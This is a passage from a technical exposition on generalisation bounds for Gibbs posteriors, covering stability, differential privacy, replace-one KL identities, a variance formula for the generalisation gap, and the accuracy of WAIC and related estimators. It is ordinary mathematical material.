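The construction applies to gradient descent and its noisy version, but not to Gibbs posteriors. Its loss always lies between −4 and 4, so σ = 4 suffices. For a Gibbs posterior on the same problem with any prior, the gap is then at most 32γ/n and the mutual information at most 32γ²/n. At γ = √n the mutual information is at most 32 nats for every n, whereas for gradient descent it grows at least as fast as n³. These bounds do not determine how low a training loss the posterior reaches, which depends heavily on the prior in exponentially many dimensions.

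Another negative result does apply to Gibbs posteriors, but it limits how well they fit. A threshold classifier labels a number by whether it exceeds a cut-off. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) cites a theorem of Livni and Moran that the output of any learner able to learn all thresholds must contain an unbounded amount of information about its data. With losses between 0 and 1, the output of a Gibbs posterior contains at most γ²/(2n) nats. With n, γ and the prior fixed in advance, it therefore cannot learn every threshold on every data distribution. Its expected gap still stays below γ/(2n), but its training loss stays high if the data lie where the prior puts almost no cut-offs, because a finite γ cannot shift enough weight there.

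## Stability: the effect of replacing one training example

The mutual-information bound and the exact formula both compare the learner's output with its average over completely fresh samples. A stability analysis instead replaces one training example and measures how much the output changes. If no single example has much influence, the learner cannot have fitted any of them much better than it would fit a new one.

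### Uniform and on-average stability

Let f_S(z) = E[ℓ(W, z)], with W drawn from the learner's output distribution ρ_S, be the expected loss on a point z. A learner has uniform stability β if

|f_S(z) − f_S′(z)| ≤ β

for every point z and every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. The condition has to hold for the least typical sample and the most awkward replacement, and the data distribution plays no part in it.

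The idea dates to 1970s work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner on nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose set of possible outputs is too rich for the usual counting arguments. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability for deterministic learners, defining it by removing an example instead of replacing one. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much as removing one does. For randomised learners, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes the expectation over the learner's randomness before comparing the losses, as f_S does here.

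On-average stability uses an expected value in place of the worst case. Let Z′ᵢ be a fresh draw from the data distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with Z′ᵢ in place of Zᵢ. The quantity of interest is

(1/n) · Σᵢ E[ f_S(Z′ᵢ) − f_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(Z′ᵢ) ].

Z′ᵢ is a new point in the first term and a training point in the second, so the difference is the drop in loss on a point when that point enters the training set.

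This average drop equals the expected generalisation gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this by renaming variables. Since Z′ᵢ is independent of S, the expectation of f_S(Z′ᵢ) is the expected population risk. The expected training loss is the average over i of E[f_S(Zᵢ)]. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping the names of Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ leaves every expectation unchanged, and E[f_S(Zᵢ)] = E[f_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(Z′ᵢ)]. Subtracting the expected training loss from the expected population risk gives the result, which holds for any learner with finite expected losses. A learner with uniform stability β therefore has an expected gap of at most β.

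In the earlier example with one training example and γ = 5, uniform stability is four times the generalisation gap. Hypothesis A always has loss 0, and B has loss 0 or 1 with equal probability. On a point where B's loss is 0, the expected loss is 0 whether or not the learner trains on it. On a point where B's loss is 1, the expected loss is 0.2533 if the learner trains on an independent point instead, and 0.0067 if it trains on this one. The average reduction over the two kinds of point is 0.1233, the gap found before. Uniform stability is the largest possible change, 0.4933, which occurs when a point where B's loss is 1 replaces one where it is 0.

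### Neighbouring Gibbs posteriors and differential privacy

Suppose that S contains z where S′ contains z′, and that the two samples agree otherwise. Dividing one Gibbs posterior by the other leaves

ρ_S(w)/ρ_S′(w) = exp( (γ/n)·(ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, z)) ) · Z_γ(S′)/Z_γ(S).

For losses between 0 and 1, the exponential factor in the density ratio lies between e^(−γ/n) and e^(γ/n). The partition functions average weights that differ by factors in the same range, so their ratio lies in that range too. The density ratio is therefore between e^(−2γ/n) and e^(2γ/n) for every hypothesis. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) proves the corresponding bounds for losses between 0 and M, with 2γM/n in place of 2γ/n.

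This property is differential privacy, a standard guarantee for people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A single draw from a Gibbs posterior satisfies this with ε = 2γ/n. Privacy researchers call this sampling rule the exponential mechanism. With 10,000 records and γ = 100, ε is 0.02, so replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 2%. Each further draw from the same posterior adds another 2γ/n to ε. Replacing k records multiplies the exponent by k, so replacing all n gives a factor of e^(2γ), which gives the bound I(W;S) ≤ 2γ in the previous section.

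The density ratio also gives the uniform stability. Consider any event, such as "the loss of W on z exceeds 0.3", and let its probability be p under ρ_S and q under ρ_S′. The constant factor Z_γ(S′)/Z_γ(S) cancels when one compares odds instead of probabilities, so p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q) differ by a factor of at most e^(2γ/n). Subject to that limit, the difference p − q is largest when p and q lie symmetrically around 1/2, where it equals tanh(γ/(2n)). Integrating over all loss thresholds gives

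|f_S(z) − f_S′(z)| ≤ tanh(γ/(2n)) ≤ γ/(2n).

The bound cannot be replaced by a smaller function of γ/n. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, and their total losses on the other n − 1 examples are equal. If one hypothesis has loss 0 on z and 1 on z′, and the other has loss 1 on z and 0 on z′, then replacing z with z′ changes the posterior probability of each by exactly tanh(γ/(2n)).

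Privacy gives one more bound, which is better when the training loss is small. Because the loss is non-negative, f_S(Z′ᵢ) is at most e^(2γ/n) times f_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(Z′ᵢ). Taking expectations,

E[L(W)] ≤ e^(2γ/n) · E[L_S(W)].

At γ = n/20, the multiplicative bound implies that the expected population risk exceeds the expected training loss by at most 10.5%. The additive bound allows an excess of 0.025 at the same γ, so the multiplicative bound is tighter whenever the expected training loss is below about 0.24.

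### The exact replace-one identity

Splitting the exact formula into single-example terms failed because averaging over the other examples destroys the Gibbs form. Keeping the other n − 1 examples fixed avoids the problem, since ρ_S and ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾} are then both Gibbs posteriors. Their log-densities differ by (γ/n)·(ℓ(w, Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ)) plus a constant. Adding the two KL divergences cancels the constant and leaves

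KL(ρ_S‖ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}) + KL(ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}‖ρ_S) = (γ/n)·( [f_S(Z′ᵢ) − f_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(Z′ᵢ)] + [f_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(Zᵢ) − f_S(Zᵢ)] ).

Each square bracket is the drop in loss when a point enters the training set, so each has the gap as its expectation. Summing over i,

gap = (1/2γ) · Σᵢ E[ KL(ρ_S‖ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}) + KL(ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}‖ρ_S) ].

Aminian and colleagues state this identity and credit the idea to Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), whose on-average KL-privacy relaxes differential privacy by averaging over samples and outputs. Since Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ are interchangeable, the two divergences have the same expectation, so the gap is n/γ times the expected KL divergence between neighbouring posteriors.

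In the Gaussian-mean example with n = 100 and γ = 50, replacing one example shifts the posterior mean but leaves the variance unchanged. The expected divergence is 1/101, and multiplying it by n/γ = 2 gives the generalisation gap, 2/101. The hundred divergences sum to 0.990, which equals I + Lau, whereas the single-example terms of the previous section sum to only 0.5. Uniform stability gives no finite bound here, because one extreme enough example can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

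### A loss that is sub-Gaussian over hypotheses

Kuzborskij, Cesa-Bianchi and Szepesvári (2019), in *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle*, use replace-one stability to prove that

gap ≤ 4σ²γ/n.

The stability bounds assume that ℓ(W, z) is sub-Gaussian with scale σ when the example z is fixed and W is drawn from the Gibbs posterior. The mutual-information bound instead fixes the hypothesis and draws the example.

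Their proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan argument to hypotheses instead of data. Moving from a posterior P to a neighbouring posterior Q raises the expected loss on z by at most √(2σ²·KL(Q‖P)), so the gap is at most √(2σ²·E[KL]). They bound the expected KL divergence between neighbours by (2γ/n)·gap, and solving for the gap gives a bound of 4σ²γ/n. By the replace-one identity, the expected divergence is exactly (γ/n)·gap, so the same proof gives a bound of 2σ²γ/n. For losses between 0 and M, they state a bound of M²γ/(2n). Their theorem with σ = M/2 gives only M²γ/n, but the improved bound gives the constant they state.

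Estimating a location from heavy-tailed data shows why the choice of σ matters. Let the loss be |z − w|, the prior a standard Gaussian, and the data distribution one with finite mean but infinite variance. The loss is then not sub-Gaussian over the data for any hypothesis w. But for a fixed z, the loss changes by no more than w does, and the posterior is at least as concentrated as the prior, so σ = 1 works for every z and every sample. This bounds the gap by 2γ/n. Conversely, the condition can hold over the data and fail over the posterior. Adding w² to every loss does not change how much each hypothesis's loss varies over the data, but w² is not sub-Gaussian under a posterior with Gaussian tails.

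A σ that measures spread under the posterior can also shrink as γ grows. Suppose each example's loss has slope at most K and curvature at least m on a bounded convex set. The posterior then narrows fast enough that σ² ≤ K²/(γm), so the gap is at most 2K²/(mn) at every γ. If σ were defined over the data instead, the bound would grow in proportion to γ. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also used stability to obtain a rate of the same order, K²/(mn), for the excess risk of exact minimisation.

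The theorem of Kuzborskij and colleagues also covers a posterior conditioned on a fixed region, such as the neighbourhood of one minimum, because this is equivalent to restricting the prior to that region. For losses that grow up to quadratically in w, *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) proves uniform stability of order γc/n, where c is the log-Sobolev constant of the posterior. This constant limits how much KL divergence a small tilt of the density can create. Kuzborskij and colleagues object that, with the general estimate of c, the risk bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

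### A convexity argument that does not need the Gibbs form

The results so far on neighbouring posteriors rely on their exponential form. The bound γ/(2n) also follows from the KL penalty alone, and that proof covers many learners whose output is not a Gibbs posterior.

Let C be a convex set of distributions, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member, and let ρ_S minimise F_S(ρ) = E_ρ[L_S] + KL(ρ‖π)/γ over C. The KL divergence is 1-strongly convex in the L1 norm, the total absolute difference between two densities. In other words, the divergence of a mixture lies below the corresponding average by an amount that grows with the squared distance between the ingredients. The training-loss term is linear in ρ and does not affect this curvature. Moving a little from ρ_S towards another member ρ′ stays inside C and so cannot lower F_S. Together these facts give

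F_S(ρ′) ≥ F_S(ρ_S) + ‖ρ′ − ρ_S‖₁² / (2γ).

Now apply this to S with ρ′ = ρ_S′, apply it to S′ with ρ′ = ρ_S, and add the two inequalities. Write d for the L1 distance between ρ_S and ρ_S′. The penalties cancel, as do the losses on the n − 1 shared examples, and what remains is

d²/γ ≤ (1/n) · ( E_{ρ_S′} − E_{ρ_S} )[ ℓ(W, z) − ℓ(W, z′) ].

The bracketed function lies between −1 and 1, so its expectation changes by at most d. Hence d²/γ ≤ d/n, so the L1 distance d that the minimiser moves is at most γ/n. The expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 changes by at most half that distance, so by at most γ/(2n).

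Bousquet and Elisseeff treated KL regularisation as one of their two main families of stable learners. The argument requires that the set of allowed distributions not depend on the sample. The set can consist of, for example, distributions over a fixed list of models, distributions whose average running cost stays under a budget, or distributions within a fixed KL distance of a reference.

Gaussian distributions over network weights do not form a convex set, since a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian, and the conclusion can then fail. Suppose the hypotheses are real numbers, the prior is a standard Gaussian, γ = 50, and each example is +1 or −1. The loss on a +1 example is 0 for hypotheses above 1 and 1 for the rest, and the loss on a −1 example is 0 for hypotheses below −1 and 1 for the rest. With a large and nearly balanced sample, the Gibbs posterior puts about half its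 probability above 1 and half below −1. A Gaussian that covered both regions would also put probability between them, where the loss is 1 on every example, so the best Gaussian sits on one side. If +1 has a majority of one, its mean is about 1.59 and its standard deviation about 0.23. Replacing one +1 by −1 changes the mean to about −1.59 and leaves the standard deviation the same. The expected loss on a +1 example then rises from about 0.005 to about 1, however large n is.

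The gap can also exceed γ/(2n). If the examples are fair coin flips, the Gaussian follows the majority and its expected gap is about 0.4/√n. For a million examples this is 0.0004, sixteen times γ/(2n). Training with a KL penalty over Gaussians therefore does not have this guarantee in general, although it may still be stable on particular problems.

### From the expected gap to high probability

Ruling out large gaps on individual samples with probability 1 − δ requires knowing how much the gap fluctuates. The theorems below bound the gap averaged over the posterior. After averaging over W, S alone determines f_S, so results for deterministic learners apply with β = γ/(2n).

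Bousquet and Elisseeff use McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing one of n independent examples changes a quantity by at most c, it exceeds its mean by more than c·√(n·log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Replacing one example changes the population risk by at most β and the training loss by at most β + 1/n, so c = (γ + 1)/n and

gap on S ≤ γ/(2n) + (γ + 1)·√( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000, γ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 1.24, which is vacuous, although the expected gap is at most 0.005. The stability term is of order γ/√n, whereas the bound on the expected gap is of order γ/n. Their weaker result for average stability bounds the mean squared gap by 1/(2n) + 3β. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by 0.55 at these values, but this bound grows as 1/√δ as δ shrinks.

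Later work removed most of the excess. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy rewrite n times the gap as a sum of n terms, up to an error of 2nβ. Term i is the difference between the population risk and the loss on Zᵢ for a learner trained with Zᵢ replaced, so Zᵢ serves as a fresh test point. Each term has mean zero given the other examples and changes by at most 2β when one of them is replaced, so the sum behaves almost like a sum of independent terms. The bounds in the table also include the sampling error of a fixed hypothesis, which is of order √(log(1/δ)/n), or 0.017 here.

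| Source | Stability term, up to a constant | Value at n = 10,000, γ = 100, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β·√(n·log(1/δ)) | 0.87 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(β·log(1/δ)) | 0.12 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β·log n·log(n/δ) | 0.56 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | β·log n·log(1/δ) | 0.14 |
| Two papers from 2026 | β·log(1/δ) | 0.015 |

The 2019 term falls faster with n than the 2018 one when γ = √n, but its logarithms still make it larger at 10,000 examples. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the last factor of log n. Their follow-up, *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), replaces the worst-case sampling error with one that depends on the variance of the loss, so the bound shrinks to order 1/n when both β and the population risk are of that order.

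These rates omit constants that matter in practice. Converting the explicit moment inequality in *Algorithmic Stability I* into a tail bound gives a value of about 1.3 for the values in the table, which is again vacuous.

The remaining factor log(1/δ) is necessary for stable learners in general. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a single learning problem with bounded loss and stability β whose generalisation gap is at least a constant times β·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ, for a wide range of δ. The construction relies on rare samples in which one feature takes an extreme value.

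Gibbs posteriors do better than this worst case. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian Algorithms*, proves that, for losses between 0 and 1 and a single draw W,

L(W) − L_S(W) ≤ γ/n + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. Compared with the bound on the expected gap, this adds another γ/(2n) and the ordinary sampling error of one fixed hypothesis. The confidence level does not multiply γ. With the values in the table the bound is 0.022, and an earlier bound by Rivasplata and colleagues gives 0.10.

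The proof bounds the average of exp(λ·(L(W) − L_S(W))) over samples and draws, for λ > 0. The posterior equals the prior times exp(H(w, S)) for some function H. By the density-ratio bound, replacing one example changes H by at most 2γ/n, so for a fixed w it changes λ(L(w) − L_S(w)) + H(w, S) by at most (λ + 2γ)/n. By the exponential form of McDiarmid's inequality, the average of the exponential of this sum over samples is at most exp((λ + 2γ)²/(8n)) times the exponential of the sum's mean. That mean is the average of H, because L_S(w) averages to L(w). The exponential of the average H integrates to at most 1 under the prior by Jensen's inequality. Markov's inequality and the best choice of λ complete the proof.

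Maurer also gives a version of the bound for small training losses. If the drawn hypothesis makes no training errors, its risk is at most 5·(γ²/n² + log(1/δ)/n), or 0.0020 with the same values. The method extends to any learner whose log-density has bounded differences. For example, a learner can compute a weight vector A(S) deterministically and then draw W with density proportional to exp(−‖W − A(S)‖/s) for a noise scale s. If replacing one example moves A(S) by at most a, the bound for the Gibbs posterior holds with a/s in place of γ/n.

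## The gap as a covariance of losses

The replace-one identity compares two neighbouring posteriors directly. Another approach is to swap the example gradually and add up the change in expected loss at each step. This expresses the gap in terms of the variance, across hypotheses drawn from the posterior, of the difference in loss between two examples. Samples from a single posterior are often enough to estimate this variance, so the approach also gives practical estimates of the gap.

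### How a tilt changes an average

Take any distribution p₀ over hypotheses and tilt it by a function h, with a number t controlling the strength of the tilt:

p_t(w) = p₀(w) · exp(−t·h(w)) / N_t.

The normalising constant N_t depends on t, and the derivative of log N_t is minus the average of h under p_t. The log-density at w therefore changes at the rate

d/dt log p_t(w) = −( h(w) − E_{p_t}[h] ).

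A hypothesis loses weight when its h is above the current average and gains weight when it is below. Multiplying by the density and by any function f, and averaging over w, gives

d/dt E_{p_t}[f] = −Cov_{p_t}(f, h).

Statisticians use this rule to study how sensitive a Bayesian posterior is to its inputs. If f and h are both the training loss and t is the inverse temperature γ, the rule gives the earlier result that the average training loss falls at a rate equal to its variance as γ increases. In the earlier example with three classifiers, the variance at γ = 10 is 0.0059, and raising γ to 11 lowers the average training loss by 0.0057, from 0.1650 to 0.1593.

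Differentiating inside the integral over w is the step that needs care. Iba and Yano (2022), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*, prove the rule for a change in the weight of one example, assuming that a single integrable function dominates the integrands for all weights between 0 and 1.

### The exact variance formula

Let Z′ be a fresh example, and let G_t be the Gibbs distribution in which example Zᵢ has weight 1 − t and Z′ has weight t:

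G_t(w) ∝ π(w) · exp( −(γ/n)·[ Σ_{j≠i} ℓ(w, Z_j) + (1 − t)·ℓ(w, Zᵢ) + t·ℓ(w, Z′) ] ).

At t = 0 this is the posterior ρ_S, and at t = 1 it is the posterior ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾} for the sample with Z′ in place of Zᵢ. Moving along the path tilts the distribution by h(w) = (γ/n)·D(w), where

D(w) = ℓ(w, Z′) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ).

The expected gap is the average drop in loss on Z′ when Z′ enters the training set. Applying the derivative rule to f(w) = ℓ(w, Z′) and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

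gap = (γ/n) · E ∫₀¹ Cov_{G_t}( ℓ(W, Z′), D(W) ) dt.

Since Zᵢ and Z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names leaves the expectation unchanged. The exchange reverses the path, so that G_t becomes G_{1−t}, and it changes the sign of D. The same gap is therefore also

gap = (γ/n) · E ∫₀¹ Cov_{G_t}( −ℓ(W, Zᵢ), D(W) ) dt.

Averaging the two expressions puts D in both arguments of the covariance:

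gap = (γ/2n) · E ∫₀¹ Var_{G_t}( D(W) ) dt.

The replace-one identity gives the same result. The log-ratio of ρ_S to ρ_{S⁽ⁱ⁾} is (γ/n)·D(w) plus a constant, so the two KL divergences between them add up to (γ/n)·(E_{G₀}[D] − E_{G₁}[D]). By the derivative rule, this equals (γ/n)² times the integral of Var_{G_t}(D). Summing over the n examples and multiplying by the identity's factor of 1/(2γ) gives the variance formula.

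The earlier example with hypotheses A and B, one training example and γ = 5 illustrates the integral. If Z′ and Zᵢ give B the same loss, D is zero, since A's loss is always 0. Half the time they give B different losses. The probability of B then moves between 0.5 and 0.0067 along the path, and the integral of the variance is (0.5 − 0.0067)/5 = 0.0987. The formula gives (5/2) × ½ × 0.0987 = 0.1233, the gap found before.

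The derivation assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the variances are finite along the whole path, and that the learner samples exactly from the Gibbs posterior. The path includes distributions that the learner never uses, in which two examples have fractional weights, and Z′ is an example the learner does not have. The formula is therefore a tool for proving bounds and finding approximations.

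The variance formula extends to a test loss m that differs from the training loss ℓ, with the variance replaced by the covariance of m(W, Z′) − m(W, Zᵢ) with D(W). This covariance can be negative, and so can the expected gap in m. Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch (2023), in *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors*, interpolate between neighbouring datasets in a similar way for losses that depend on the whole distribution over parameters, as in the wide networks discussed in a later section.

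### Consequences for the size of the gap

The formula confirms that the expected gap is never negative. It is zero only if, for almost every pair of examples, D(w) is the same for every hypothesis that the prior allows, because the data then do not favour one hypothesis over another.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, D lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1, which again gives the bound γ/(2n). The variance is also at most the average of D², which is at most the average of ℓ(W, Z′) + ℓ(W, Zᵢ). If hypotheses drawn along the path have an average loss of r on the two examples, the gap is therefore at most γr/n. For a classifier that errs 2% of the time, this bound is 25 times smaller than γ/(2n).

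If the losses are unbounded but the loss on each of the two examples has standard deviation at most σ under every G_t, then the standard deviation of D is at most 2σ and the gap is at most 2σ²γ/n. This bound has the improved constant for the theorem of Kuzborskij and colleagues, but it requires only finite variance, whereas they assume sub-Gaussian tails.

The posterior usually narrows as γ increases, so the factor γ in front of the integral does not by itself make the gap grow. In the Gaussian-mean example, D(w) equals −2w(Z′ − Zᵢ) plus a constant, and every G_t has variance 1/(1 + 2γ), so the variance of D is 4(Z′ − Zᵢ)²/(1 + 2γ) along the whole path. Since (Z′ − Zᵢ)² averages 2, the formula gives 4γ/(n(1 + 2γ)), which is the exact gap at every γ.

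The earlier bound of 2K²/(mn), for losses with slope at most K and curvature at least m, comes from the same cancellation. For these losses the variance of D is at most 4K²/(γm), so γ cancels in the formula.

### Estimating the gap from one posterior

To turn the formula into an estimate, replace every G_t by the posterior ρ_S that the learner already has. The variance of D splits into the variance of the loss on Z′, plus the variance of the loss on Zᵢ, minus twice their covariance. Averaged over two fresh examples, the covariance equals the posterior variance of the population risk L(W). In Bayesian models with many data, this is much smaller than the variance of a single example's loss, because L is flat near its minimum. Dropping it, and using the training examples in place of fresh ones, leaves

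gap ≈ (γ/n) · (1/n) Σᵢ Var_{ρ_S}( ℓ(W, Zᵢ) ).

One can compute this by drawing a few thousand hypotheses from the posterior, recording each one's loss on every training example, and taking the variance over hypotheses for each example. The result is the average of those variances multiplied by γ/n. This requires no refitting and no test data.

Watanabe arrived at this estimator by a different route, for log-loss with γ = nβ. The sum of the per-example variances, V, is the functional variance, and the estimated gap is βV/n. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proves that two predictors have the same expected gap to leading order. One predicts with a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and the other averages the predicted probabilities over the posterior. For both,

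gap = 2β · ( average training loss of a single draw − training loss of the averaged prediction ) + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. Averaging the probabilities lowers the training loss by about V/(2n), so the right-hand side is approximately βV/n. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds this correction to the training loss of the averaged prediction, and a second version adds it to the average training loss of a single draw.

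A model is regular if different parameters give different predictions and the loss has a proper quadratic minimum. If a regular model contains the true distribution, its expected gap in log-loss is about d/n at every β, where d is the number of parameters. If it does not contain the true distribution, the trace of IJ⁻¹ replaces d, where I is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient at the best parameter and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk there. In the Gaussian-mean example, d = 1, and the limit is 2/n rather than 1/n because the squared loss is twice the log-loss of a unit-variance Gaussian.

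Neural networks, mixtures and many other models are singular, because whole families of parameters give the same predictions. For these models the expected gap is 2ν/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is the limit of βV/2 averaged over samples and can depend on β. *Dead Directions* (2026) restates the result that, at β = 1, the expected generalisation loss is the best possible loss plus λ/n, where λ is a second constant, and the expected training loss is the best possible loss plus (λ − 2ν)/n.

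Watanabe's theorem requires a compact parameter set, a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of the parameters with finite sixth moments, and a true distribution within the model. It keeps β fixed as n grows, so γ grows in proportion to n. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) allows true distributions outside the model, under an extra condition near the optimum that some singular models violate. It also shows that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a posterior fitted to the others, differ only by terms of order n⁻² at β = 1 and n^(−3/2) at other temperatures.

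Iba and Yano extend the method to any pair of losses. If the posterior uses the training loss ℓ and the user cares about a different loss m, their posterior covariance information criterion estimates the gap in m as

(γ/n) · (1/n) Σᵢ Cov_{ρ_S}( m(W, Zᵢ), ℓ(W, Zᵢ) ).

When m = ℓ is the log-loss, this is the functional-variance correction. The proof reduces the weight of example i from 1 to 0 and keeps the first-order term in the change of its loss. It assumes that the second-order term is small compared with the generalisation error, and that removing one example changes the population risk by a similarly small amount. Both assumptions are natural if "generalisation error" means the excess over the best possible risk, which typically shrinks like 1/n. If it means the whole risk, which usually stays above a positive constant, the theorem allows errors as large as the gap.

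### Accuracy in experiments

In 2010, Watanabe tested WAIC on a small neural network with three tanh hidden units and 18 parameters, fitted to data from a network with one hidden unit. The experiment used 100 training sets of 200 examples each, with β = 1. The generalisation error averaged 0.0264 and the training error −0.0511, each measured relative to the loss of the true network, so the average gap was 0.0775. The functional-variance correction averaged 0.0789. Estimating the gap as the number of parameters divided by the number of examples would have given 18/200 = 0.09.

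WAIC estimates the expected gap well in this experiment, but it is not a guarantee for an individual sample. Across the 100 training sets, the correlation between WAIC and the generalisation error was −0.873, so WAIC tended to be low on the samples where the true error was high. Watanabe's theory predicts this. At β = 1 the generalisation error and the leave-one-out error of the same sample add up to approximately 2λ/n, which does not vary between samples, so when one is above its average the other tends to be below.

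The 2007 paper reports a similar test on 25 samples of 500 examples each, using reduced-rank regression, in which the output is a linear function of the input with a low-rank coefficient matrix. For the four models that contained the true distribution, the average WAIC was between 9% and 12% below the average generalisation error. The standard deviation of WAIC across samples was about a quarter to a third of its mean.

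The variances must be computed for each example separately and then summed, which differs from taking the variance of the total loss because the losses on different examples vary together. For a Gaussian mean with a flat prior and β = 1, the per-example variances of the log-loss sum to about 1, while the total log-loss has variance ½. In the network experiment, Watanabe tested a criterion based on the variance of the total loss for comparison. It averaged 0.0415, against a generalisation error of 0.0264.

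*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) treats the two quantities as equal, so its claim that ν is a specific heat (the response of a physical system's energy to temperature) does not hold as stated. Its experiments still show how the fluctuation varies with temperature. In a two-component Gaussian mixture and in reduced-rank regression, each with 200 examples, the estimated fluctuation fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2. The estimate weights the variance by β², whereas Watanabe's definition uses β, which would make the fall steeper. In these singular models the posterior variance shrank more than enough to offset the growth in γ, whereas in a regular model the two would cancel.

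Iba and Yano tested their estimates for general losses by training logistic regression on 50 examples at a time from two public datasets, one of genuine and forged banknotes and one of census records used to predict income. They sampled 3,980 parameter vectors from each posterior and measured performance with three losses, including the misclassification rate, which is not differentiable. Their estimates were close to the average test loss for all three, as were those from importance-sampling cross-validation, which reweights the posterior draws to imitate leaving an example out.

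The two methods differed on a regression problem with 50 examples, one of which had an input value R far from the others. For squared loss they agreed up to R = 3, but from R = 4 the importance-sampling estimate had the larger bias. The unusual example could also be identified from its covariance term, which was by far the largest of the 50.

### When the estimators fail

The estimators use the posterior at one end of the path in place of the whole path. This is accurate only if removing one example barely changes the posterior. That condition fails in the example with hypotheses A and B, where at γ = 5 the true gap is 0.1233 but the functional-variance estimate averages 0.0166. If B's loss on the training example is 1, the posterior gives B almost no probability, so the variance is tiny. If B's loss is 0, the posterior gives A and B equal probability, but both have loss 0, so the variance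 is zero. The disagreement that produces the gap appears only on examples that the learner has not trained on.

For losses between 0 and 1, the second-order term that Iba and Yano discard is at most γ²/(8n²) per example. With n = 10,000 and γ = 100, this maximum is 0.0000125, which is negligible compared with the bound γ/(2n) = 0.005. At γ = n, the maximum is 0.125. The estimate is then reliable only if the posterior is concentrated enough that each example's loss varies little.

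Small γ causes the opposite error. At γ = 0.5 the same example has a gap of 0.031 and an average estimate of 0.059. The approximation dropped a covariance that is not small here, because the posterior is still spread over hypotheses with very different population risks. The estimate exceeds the gap by roughly γ/n times the posterior variance of L(W).

A strong prior centred in the wrong place has the same effect, even at moderate γ. Suppose the loss is squared error, the true mean is 3, the data have variance 1, the prior is centred at 0 with variance 0.01, n = 100 and γ = 50. The expected gap is 0.010, but the covariance estimate averages 0.032. (Iba and Yano's equation gives the extra term the opposite sign, but the calculation in their appendix implies an overestimate.) To correct this, Iba and Yano divide the log-prior equally among the examples, so that removing an example also removes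 its share of the prior.

Another remedy follows directly from the variance formula. It replaces the average per-example variance with the average of ½·Var(ℓ(W, Zᵢ) − ℓ(W, Z_j)) over all pairs of different training examples, multiplied by γ/n. Up to a factor n/(n − 1), this equals the earlier estimate minus γ/n times the posterior variance of the training loss. In the example with the strong prior, it brings the estimate back to 0.010, and its bias relative to the gap vanishes as γ → 0. It does not correct the underestimate at large γ/n.

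*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) compares WAIC with exact leave-one-out results on real datasets. Its simulations suggest that WAIC is unreliable if the posterior variance of the log-density exceeds 0.4 for any example. The table gives root mean square errors in the total log-density of each dataset. The comparison method, PSIS-LOO, is importance-sampling cross-validation with the largest weights smoothed.

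| Dataset and model | WAIC, 4,000 draws | WAIC, 16,000 draws | PSIS-LOO, 4,000 draws | PSIS-LOO, 16,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, hierarchical | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stack loss, normal errors | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Leukaemia survival, raw cell count | 2.30 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Leukaemia survival, log cell count | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Radon in 919 houses, multilevel | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

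Quadrupling the number of draws hardly improves WAIC, because most of its error is bias from the truncated expansion. In the leukaemia rows, the error depends heavily on one influential patient. Taking the logarithm of the white blood cell count makes that patient less extreme and reduces the error to about an eighth. PSIS-LOO also fails in such cases, but the user can detect this from the estimated tail of its weights and refit the model without the few examples concerned.

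WAIC's correction can be much too small when priors are weak and each parameter depends on a single observation. In the eight-schools data, each school has its own effect and one measurement. As Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the measurements by increasing factors, the population distribution of the effects flattened, and WAIC's correction tended to half the number of parameters, about 4 for 8 schools. The exact leave-one-out correction can exceed 8, and it grows without limit as the prior for the left-out school becomes flat.

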